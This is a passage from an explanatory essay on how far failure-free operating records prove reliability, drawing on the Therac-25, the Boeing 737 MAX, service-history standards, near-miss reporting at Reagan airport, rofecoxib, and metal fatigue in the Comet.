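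The Therac-25's software grew out of a program begun in 1972 for an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and it shared routines with another, the Therac-20. But the earlier machines also had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented the beam from coming on in a dangerous state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on the software.

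In Tyler, Texas, two patients died after Therac-25 overdoses in the spring of 1986. The operator had entered the wrong type of treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software missed it, so the machine's settings did not match. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but nobody recognized it there until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the interlocks had kept it from injuring anyone. The error may have left traces, since NYU lecture notes mention blown fuses on the Therac-20 that nobody followed up.

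An interlock can hide how often software fails. Suppose the software prepares a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlock misses one such beam in 1,000. Patients would then suffer an overdose once in 10 million treatments, and a hospital could run the machine for decades without an injury. Without the interlock, the same software would cause an overdose once in 10,000 treatments. The record without injuries was evidence that the software and the interlock were safe together, but AECL carried over only the software.

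AECL used past operation as a reason not to look for such errors. Its March 1983 safety analysis left out remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safer because people have used it extensively elsewhere. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs, and that rewriting software may sometimes be safer than reusing it.

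### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that regulators first certified in 1967. Airlines began flying it in May 2017 and had no fatal crash for seventeen months. Then Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that was new to the MAX. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Fifty years of flying earlier 737s provided no evidence about how crews would cope with this, because those aircraft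 did not have MCAS. The industry's reluctance to depart from familiar designs, which Downer calls "design stability", did not prevent this small but very important change.

Boeing's safety analysis also fell out of date before the aircraft entered service. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing changed MCAS during flight testing, after analysing what would happen if parts of the system failed, and did not repeat the analysis. Its table of hazards still gave the preliminary limits on how far MCAS could move the tail. Boeing also removed MCAS from the crew manual and relied on pilots to recognize a malfunction and respond correctly. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds,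 but in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten and called the result catastrophic.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover from such a dive. On 3 December 2018 it completed an estimate of the remaining risk. It expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet if nobody corrected MCAS. It assumed that the fleet would be 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly.

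The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019, a decision that its own estimate makes easier to understand. The estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Between the two accidents, the MAX fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft and accumulated only about 110 aircraft-years. The estimate therefore implied a roughly 1% chance of another crash in that time.

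One did, which is strong evidence that the estimate was too low. The most likely weakness is the assumption about crews, since the predicted number of crashes rises in proportion to the share who respond wrongly. If one crew in ten responded wrongly, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes. The House Committee thought the assumed figure of one in 100 was far too optimistic, given how Boeing's test pilot had fared. Most airline crews had not known that MCAS existed, so there was little relevant experience from which to estimate the share.

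The FAA told FlightGlobal in December 2019 that such estimates were one of several tools it regularly used, and that a new one had supported its decision to ground the MAX after the second crash. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. A panel of the US National Academies later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations for improving it. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

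### When regulators accept service history

Regulators have had to decide in advance which past operation to count as evidence. In civil aviation, the question usually comes up when a manufacturer wants to use software developed for another purpose or to an older standard, and cannot supply all the development records that DO-178C, the current airborne software standard, calls for. The manufacturer may then offer the software's service history, the documented record of its use. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a study for the FAA, explains that an acceptable history can satisfy some of the standard's objectives but not all of them.

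The FAA also paid for a guide to judging such histories, Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* (2002). It was written for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, and is advice rather than official policy. Its questions cover the length of service, the control of changes, the similarity of use, and the detection and reporting of errors.

Flight hours are a poor measure of length of service for a function that runs only during landing, so the manufacturer should probably count landings instead. DO-178B sets no minimum length of service. A committee later tried to agree on one for ground systems, with longer periods for more critical software. It gave up because the proposals were based on software reliability theory, which some members did not consider mature.

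The manufacturer must also know which version of the software produced which part of the history, because some customers install a vendor's corrections and others do not. Only versions that are clearly similar to the proposed one should count. After a major change, someone has to decide whether to restart the record from zero, and DO-178B does not explain when to do this. Some reliability models restart it, on the grounds that the software with the record is no longer the software in use, while others try to adjust for the change.

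A record can shrink drastically when only use under similar conditions counts. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of a program with 10,000 copies in use, of which only ten operate in conditions like those the manufacturer has in mind. Only the history of those ten then counts. The hardware, the users' training and how long they leave the product running also matter. The US Army's Patriot missile system was meant to run for hours at a time and to shoot down aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against ballistic missiles and kept it on for days. Its clock slowly drifted, and at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia it failed to intercept an incoming Scud.

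A history is also weak evidence if users did not report failures. Customers who work around a problem may stop reporting it, and some vendors record only the first report of each fault. Ferrell and Ferrell therefore want evidence of how the vendor defined, classified and tracked problems, as well as how many it recorded.

Few histories pass all these tests. Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing guidance into decision diagrams and found that most paths ended with the assessor discarding the history. Using the diagrams requires detailed information that companies often have not collected. Mutuel and colleagues instead proposed judging a product at the level of the whole system and setting a minimum period of service for each level of criticality.

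### "Proven in use" in industry and cars

Outside aviation, two standards give numerical targets. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Both allow a manufacturer to argue that a product is "proven in use".

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and the highest fewer than one in 100 million. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 and 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, respectively, to support these levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the highest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, and it would take 30,000 demands without one to support that level.

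ISO 26262 sets its own limits on incidents in service. It grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, and specifies how many hours without an incident are enough at each grade:

| Grade | Highest acceptable incident rate | Hours required without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million hours | 12 million |
| B and C | 1 in 100 million hours | 120 million |
| D | 1 in 1 billion hours | 1.2 billion |

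The required hours are 1.2 times the inverse of the rate, rather than three times, because ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence. But 1.2 billion hours is still far more than most aviation products could accumulate. The world's airliners would need about fifteen years to fly that many hours, whereas a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would take three. A common car part can therefore qualify for a grade that a common aircraft part could hardly reach through service alone, provided that the manufacturer leaves the part unchanged and learns of its failures.

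Under IEC 61508, the record must come from an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so experience from before the change should still count as some evidence. The three disasters above do not refute this objection, because inquiries examine reused software only when it fails. They do show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since the guidance software on Ariane 5 had hardly changed.

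### How much of an old record survives

An assessor who accepts only part of an old record as evidence needs a way to decide how much to accept. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a method that depends on a single judgement, how confident the assessor is that the new setting is no worse than the old one.

Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through a city in autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count exposure in scenarios, each a short sequence of events on the road. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and begins with three beliefs:

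- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios
- 80% confidence that the same is true in summer
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter

Some evidence supports the last belief, since 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with only 9% of summer ones. The answer is a worst case because it comes from conservative Bayesian inference.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 in summer, so each earlier winter scenario counts for only about an eighth of a new summer one.

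Further winter driving adds less and less. A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that the assessor sees three possibilities:

- an 80% chance that the car is good in both seasons, failing in 1 in 10,000 scenarios
- a 10% chance that it is bad in both, failing in 1 in 1,000
- a 10% chance that it is good in winter but bad in summer

A thousand winter scenarios without a failure raise confidence in the car's summer performance from 80% to 85%, mostly because they make it less likely that the car is bad in both seasons. Five thousand raise it to just under 89%. After that it stops rising, because a car that is bad only in summer would have the same winter record as a car that is good all year. Summer driving can distinguish the two, and 1,000 summer scenarios without a failure, added to the 5,000 winter ones, would raise confidence to 95%. The highest confidence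 that winter scenarios alone can give depends on how much the assessor initially doubted that winter performance carries over to summer.

Under the most pessimistic assumptions, a longer record from the old conditions can be a disadvantage. Salako and colleagues considered a self-driving car that moves to a new city, where an assessor needs 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one fatal event in 100 million miles. Miles driven in the old city without a fatal event at first reduce the number the car has to drive in the new one, sometimes to zero. But in the cases they compared, confidence peaked at around 500 million miles in the old city, and with enough miles there, the number required in the new city grows without limit. This happens because a very long record without fatal events suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for a car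 that is almost perfect there and much worse in the new city, and the method uses the worst case those beliefs allow. The result suggests that the assessor should look for evidence connecting the two cities, not that the car should drive fewer miles.

None of these calculations tests the judgement that the new setting is no worse than the old one. Ariane's engineers could have had high confidence in it in good faith and, using the formula, they would have counted every Ariane 4 flight as evidence that Ariane 5 was reliable. The judgement is most convincing when someone has compared the two settings condition by condition and knows which conditions cause trouble.

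Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider only changes in the setting and leave updates to the car itself for later work. The mathematics of Salako and colleagues can handle a new version of a system, but the assessor must justify a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. They suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems less reliable, since corrections sometimes introduce new faults. This is hard to do for a product that changes often, as AI models do every few months. If an assessor is 95% sure that each update does no harm, and the updates are independent, the chance that ten updates have all done no harm is about 60%.

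## Reporting that would have caught the failures

A product that never changes can still build up a clean record because nobody noticed its failures, or because the people who noticed did not report them. The rule of three assumes that observers caught every failure. Suppose instead that failures occur at a rate *r*, that observers detect and report a share *d* of them, and that the record covers an exposure *T*. The expected number of reports is *d* × *r* × *T*, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−*drT*). Setting that chance to 5% gives

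*95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/(dT)*

For a million flights without a reported failure, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures reported | Equivalent number of fully observed flights | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All (*d* = 1) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| One in ten (*d* = 0.1) | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| One in a hundred (*d* = 0.01) | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

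The share depends on the kind of failure. It is practically one for an airliner crash, so the calculations for the Boeing 787 needed no correction. It was zero for the wiring faults in Deepwater Horizon's emergency system, because the weekly tests never exercised that system. When *d* is zero, the formula gives no upper bound.

Assessors seldom know *d*, and using a best guess can badly overstate the evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that observers report every failure or only one in a hundred. Using the average share, about one half, would put the bound for a million flights at 1 in 168,000. But if the failure rate were 1 in 4,300, there would still be a 5% chance of no reports, almost entirely because reporting might be poor. The true bound is therefore 1 in 4,300, almost forty times higher.

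A clean record alone can't show whether the equipment is good or the reporting is bad, because either can produce one. The assessor needs an outside check on *d*, the share of failures that get reported. Testers can plant known faults and count how many are reported, or compare the reports with an independent measurement of the same events.

### Counting near misses

Precursors give the assessor something to count when there are no accidents. The usual calculation is

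*accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident*

Suppose an airport has handled a million landings with 100 dangerously close encounters and no collisions. By the rule of three, the absence of collisions puts the collision rate below 1 in 333,000 landings. Close encounters occur once in 10,000 landings, and 100 of them are enough to estimate that rate to within about 20%. If one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, the collision rate is 1 in 10 million landings, thirty times lower than the bound from the absence of collisions alone.

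The weakness of this estimate is the figure of one collision per 1,000 encounters, which is often a guess. If the right figure is one in 100, the airport should expect a collision every million landings, and if it is one in 10,000, every 100 million. The airport can't narrow that range using its own record. By the rule of three, 100 encounters without a collision show only that fewer than 3% of encounters end in one. Multiplying 3% by one encounter in 10,000 landings gives 3 in a million, the same bound that the clean record gave without counting near misses. Counting them improves the estimate only if evidence about how often they end in collision comes from elsewhere, such as other airports or a simulation of how aircraft move when they get that close.

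Minor events may also have different causes from disasters. The companies on Deepwater Horizon had low injury rates, but the precautions that prevent falls and crushed fingers do little to prevent a blowout. The 71 kicks that Transocean logged in 2009 were much better precursors, because a blowout begins as a kick. A precursor is most informative when it follows the same course as an accident and is stopped just before the end. International aviation rules define a "serious incident" this way, as an event that had a high probability of an accident and differs from one only in its result.

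One such event preceded the crash of TWA flight 514. On 1 December 1974 its crew misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

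### Aviation's reporting system

That crash led to one of the four main parts of aviation's present system, which combines compulsory reports, confidential reports, recorded flight data and independent investigations. These parts overlap because each misses events that another may catch.

Compulsory reports cover the events that regulators already know to be dangerous. In Britain, organisations must send these reports to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). According to the CAA's *Mandatory occurrence reports*, the number rose from 21,031 in 2015 to 62,215 in 2025, although flying did not become three times as dangerous. The number also depends on the share of events that people report, so a rise can be a good sign that people are reporting more of them. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, monitors the number of reports as a sign of changes in safety culture.

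For the same reason, a total count of reports is a poor measure of risk. In the CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026), more than a quarter of all reports concern interference with satellite navigation, so more jamming would raise the total even if aircraft came no closer to colliding. Only 232 of the year's roughly 62,000 occurrences were accidents or serious incidents, and about 85% of those involved private aircraft or drones, leaving about 35 for the rest of aviation. No passenger on a scheduled British airline has died in an accident for over 35 years, so the regulator has to look for trends in less serious events.

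People are reluctant to report their own mistakes, especially to an authority that can suspend their licences. After the TWA crash, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not police pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system now usually receives over 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers.

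According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years, though it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the strip of the form bearing the reporter's name, and destroy the original.

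These terms give pilots a strong reason to report a mistake that the FAA might discover anyway. The incentive is weaker for a mistake that nobody else saw, and weaker still for a hazard that the reporter did not notice. ASRS also cannot correct anything itself, but it has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can.

Flight recorders capture some of what people miss or choose not to report. The CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes* requires British operators of aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes to analyse flight data routinely, without using it to punish anyone. The software looks for departures from flight manual limits and standard procedures. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* specifies that the programme must include every such aircraft, so that an operator cannot choose a favourable sample. In the United States, an industry and government programme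 called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. These systems do not depend on anyone's honesty to detect events, but they can find only what the aircraft records and what an analyst has set the software to look for.

Accident investigators study far fewer events in far more depth. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) received 783 notifications in 2025 and opened one formal investigation and 23 field investigations. It investigated another 56 by correspondence and only recorded 131 more. Investigators can find out why a failure happened, which a count of reports cannot show, and they can examine the regulator as well as the airline. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the FAA, which mattered a great deal in its largest recent case.

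### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The collision challenges confidence in aviation's reporting because every part of the system described above was operating around the airport, and most of them had recorded warnings.

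The jet, flown by PSA Airlines, was approaching runway 33. The helicopter was flying down the river on a published helicopter route that passed beneath the approach. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the river's eastern bank at the maximum altitude for that stretch, 200 feet, would have been only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Keeping them apart depended on the helicopter crews seeing and avoiding the planes, which is known as visual separation, because the FAA had not designed the route to separate them.

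One controller was handling both planes and helicopters that night. He twice approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, after they told him they had the jet in sight. The jet was one of five planes approaching from the south in the dark. About 17 seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked the words. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

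The NTSB then looked for earlier signs of danger. It found these records of close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport:

| Record | Close encounters | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, for their own pilots; ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
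| Reports to NASA's ASRS | 33, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| Collision-avoidance commands in airliners' recorders | 78, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines, for their own aircraft; ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 of the 15,214 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

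The last row is a record without failures. The Army's near-miss system contained 24 events from elsewhere and none from near the airport, although military helicopters made about four fifths of the flights on Washington's helicopter routes. Reporting was voluntary, and the Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety; it had wanted to, but had no money for such a programme. Helicopter crews often could not have known there was anything to report, because a plane's collision-avoidance system warns the plane's pilots and nobody routinely told the helicopter's operator afterwards. The Army's record therefore had a *d* close to zero, so the lack of reports from near the airport was almost no evidence of safety there.

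The other rows give a rough estimate of the share of close encounters that airline pilots reported. The pilots filed about 18 reports a year. Another set of radar data shows helicopters on the two main river routes coming within 500 feet of a plane about 67 times a year, and within 1,000 feet nearly 800 times. Even if every report concerned an encounter within 500 feet, the pilots reported only about a quarter of those encounters. With the limit at 1,000 feet, the share is about 2%. The reports and the radar data cover different periods, and the NTSB points out that pilots who safely kept another aircraft in sight had no reason to report it. The estimate mainly shows how strongly *d* depends on what counts as a failure.

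The radar data also allow a precursor calculation. The 85 closest encounters occurred over 39 months, or about 26 a year, among 944,179 airline operations. If one in 1,000 such encounters ended in a collision, the airport should have expected a collision about every 38 years, or about every four years if one in 100 did. Either rate would have justified moving a helicopter route, so uncertainty about the share of encounters that end in a collision would not have mattered much here.

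Nobody did the calculation. ASIAS counted the encounters for the NTSB in the days and weeks after the collision. The FAA had the radar data before the collision but did not routinely count the encounters in it, and it had no agreed definition of "too close". One of its computer systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. But the staff who reviewed them mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and under visual separation a helicopter could pass very close to a plane without breaking one. They classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision.

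National comparisons made the airport look safe, but they did not cover the low altitude at which the collision happened. The airport's planes received 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. The system stops giving these commands below 900 feet to avoid distracting crews with false alarms, and the helicopters passed under the approaches at a few hundred feet. A lesser warning remains active at low altitude, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record it.

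PSA Airlines had no access to the radar data. It required its pilots to report collision-avoidance commands, which are not issued below 900 feet, so conflicts below that height went unreported unless a pilot volunteered the information. Its reviews found no unusual risk of collision with helicopters.

Some people recognized the warning before the disaster, even though most of the 15,214 encounters were probably uneventful. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopter traffic. The group proposed moving or removing that part of the route and marking "hotspots" on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused to mark them on the grounds that hotspots are for traffic on the ground. FAA rules also required a review of the routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

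Some staff had reason not to report at all. A former quality control specialist at the control tower told investigators that planes often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most of these cases went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation for raising the problem. But the tower's operations manager described its safety culture as robust.

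Past success also made the danger harder to see on the night of the collision. Controllers had come to expect visual separation to work because it had worked so often, the NTSB's chair explained to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). This made departures from what they expected harder to notice, especially for a busy controller. A clean record can therefore lead people to catch a smaller share of failures, which makes later clean operation weaker evidence of reliability.

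Recording near misses at Washington did not prevent the collision, because the records did not lead to action. A report has to reach someone who recognises the danger and can remove it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned, after the collision, that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms. The FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport within seven weeks of the collision. The NTSB has since recommended a standard definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters and prompt notice to everyone involved.

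### Rofecoxib

Anyone who looked at the radar data could recognise a close encounter near Washington, but nobody could tell whether the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had caused a particular patient's heart attack or stroke. The drug company Merck introduced rofecoxib in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but these are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack therefore had little reason to suspect the drug or report the case.

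Rofecoxib's sale ended because of evidence from APPROVe, a trial testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. The roughly 1,300 people taking it had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 among about the same number taking a placebo. So roughly half of the events among people taking the drug would have happened anyway, and nothing about an individual event showed whether the drug had caused it. Doctors could not have detected the harm from their own experience, because a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib for a year had a 22% chance of seeing no such event, compared with 46% if the drug had been harmless.

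A harm that resembles ordinary illness is much harder to detect than one that is unmistakable. Suppose a drug causes one serious reaction in 10,000 patient-years. If the reaction never occurs otherwise and doctors report every case, 30,000 patient-years without a report rule out that rate at the 95% level. If the reaction looks like a heart attack, and heart attacks and similar events occur at the rate in APPROVe's placebo group, the extra cases are hard to distinguish from chance variation in the number of ordinary ones. Researchers would need about six million patient-years on the drug, and as many without it, for the expected excess to reach twice that variation.

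Rofecoxib's effect was much larger than that, so a trial with about 3,000 patient-years in each group could find it. In 2000, an earlier trial, VIGOR, had already found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among patients on another painkiller, naproxen. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or, as Merck argued, that naproxen protected the heart. For harms of this kind, knowing how many cases to expect without the product matters more than the number of reports.

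### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Even when an operator records every failure, the log may leave out details that the assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each manoeuvre the car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but some logs record only that it failed, not which kind of failure occurred.

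An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor is good, meaning that it fails once in a million decisions and that only one failure in 1,000 is a missed danger. The alternative is a bad monitor that fails once in 100,000 decisions, with half of its failures being missed dangers. After 300,000 decisions, the assessor's confidence depends on the log:

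| What the log shows | Confidence that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| No failures | 99% |
| One failure of unknown type | 93% |
| One needless intervention | 96% |
| One missed danger | 3% |

If the log does not record the type of failure, the assessor remains fairly confident, because a good monitor's rare failures are nearly always needless interventions. That confidence is badly misplaced if the failure was a missed danger. When there are no failures, there is no type to record, so a less detailed log makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad found the same in their own model, where all the assessors needed equally long failure-free records, however detailed the logs.

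Their main result is that even careful assessors can be too optimistic when a log is vague. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case, but only about the data it receives. In one of their cases, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log gives the type of failure, the assessor needs to see about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. If it doesn't, the same method requires roughly a thousandth as many.

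That comparison assumes that both types of failure are possible. If the assessor cannot justify this assumption, the gap is infinite. The most pessimistic view is then that a good monitor never makes the kind of mistake that has just occurred. A single failure of known type therefore rules out the possibility that the monitor is good, and no later success can restore confidence. An assessor with the vaguer log would never reach this conclusion.

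When a log cannot be improved, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the result for every possible split of the failures between the types and use the lowest. Their reliability targets are illustrations, not requirements for real cars, and they assume that somebody has correctly judged each decision. Judging a decision can be difficult even with full data. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. They can do this only if the car saved enough data at the time, so a company that waits until its first failure to start recording failure types may be unable to classify that failure.

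## Known ways of failing

Even perfect reporting cannot reveal a failure that has not had time to develop. A metal part may carry its load for 20,000 flights while a crack grows inside it, and the log of those flights will accurately show no failures. To judge such a log, an assessor needs to know how the part fails. The assessor can then decide whether to count flights, hours or years of use, and judge whether the failure rate will stay the same. Knowing how the part fails can also justify some confidence before the record starts.

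### Clean records of ageing parts

The rule of three assumes that a part is as likely to fail on its first flight as on its ten-thousandth. Parts that wear out do not behave like this. Reliability engineers often describe them with the Weibull distribution:

*share of parts that fail by age t = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^β)*

Here η sets the typical life of the part, and β sets how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant if β is one and rises as the part ages if β is larger.

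Suppose that 100 parts have each made 10,000 flights without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the share that fail by that age is about 3%, whatever the value of β. The bound for 20,000 flights depends heavily on β:

| β | Upper bound on the share that fail by 20,000 flights (100 parts) | The same, for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 38% | 5% |
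| 10 (nearly fixed life) | 100% | 95% |

In the bottom row, nearly every part could fail before it doubles its age, even after ten million flights without a failure. A clean record cannot show which row applies, because estimating β requires the ages at which parts failed, and none have. Engineers have to estimate β from tests that run parts until they fail, from data on similar parts, or from an understanding of what wears the part out.

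### How a crack grows

Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too weak to break the metal by itself. Every flight loads an airliner's cabin once, as the crew pressurises it and then releases the pressure. Engineers therefore measure a cabin's age in flights, or cycles, rather than in hours, which can be very misleading. The Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988 had flown only about 35,000 hours, but it had made almost 90,000 flights because it flew short hops between islands. The MD-11 cargo plane that lost an engine in Kentucky in 2025 had flown about 92,992 hours in 21,043 cycles, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The 737 had flown less than half as many hours as the MD-11 but more than four times as many cycles.

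The usual formula for crack growth is Paris' law:

*growth per cycle = C × (ΔK)^m*

ΔK measures how much the stress at the tip of the crack varies during a cycle. It rises in proportion to the load and to the square root of the crack's length. *C* and *m* depend on the material, and *m* usually lies between two and four for common structural metals. If *m* is four, doubling the load makes a crack grow sixteen times as fast, and doubling the crack's length makes it grow four times as fast. Each doubling in length then takes half as many flights as the one before. With invented numbers:

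| Crack length | Flights until it doubles | Flights until it reaches 32 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 20,000 | 38,750 |
| 2 mm | 10,000 | 18,750 |
| 4 mm | 5,000 | 8,750 |
| 8 mm | 2,500 | 3,750 |
| 16 mm | 1,250 | 1,250 |

If the part breaks when the crack reaches 32 mm, the crack spends more than half of its life growing from 1 mm to 2 mm, when it is hard to see and does not affect the aircraft's performance.

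The table can be used to set an inspection schedule. If the inspectors' equipment can detect a 4 mm crack, they have 8,750 flights to find it, and inspecting every 4,375 flights gives them two chances. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, and the misses are independent, both inspections will miss one crack in a hundred. Inspectors who relied on their eyes and could see only cracks of 16 mm or longer would have to inspect every 625 flights to get two chances.

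Engineers call a structure damage-tolerant if it can carry its loads with a crack in it until somebody finds the crack. The case for such a structure depends on how fast cracks grow, how small a crack inspectors can find and how large a crack the part can bear, rather than on a long failure-free record. Engineers can measure all three in a laboratory, though their measurements can be wrong.

### The Comet

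Airlines had flown the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, for less than two years when one broke up near the island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, engineers modified the parts they suspected, though they did not yet know the cause. The Comets went back into service in late March, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples.

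Government scientists at Farnborough put the fuselage of a third Comet in a tank of water and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of flight, while jacks moved the wings. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that they could simulate a three-hour flight in five minutes. The cabin skin gave way near a window after the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours, or about 3,000 flights. According to a minister's statement in Hansard (1955), the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955) blamed the Elba crash on fatigue of the pressure cabin. The inquiry could not say definitely what caused the Naples crash, because nobody had been able to salvage the wreckage.

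De Havilland's own fatigue test of the cabin had given much better results. The test section went through more than 16,000 pressure cycles, which Military Wiki equates to about 40,000 hours of airline service. The Naples aircraft had flown for only about 2,700 hours, or some 900 flights. Individual fatigue lives vary, so engineers divide the life they measure in a test by a safety factor, often between three and five. A factor of that size would just about account for the difference between 9,000 hours in the tank and 2,700 in service, but not for the difference between De Havilland's 16,000 test cycles and 900 flights.

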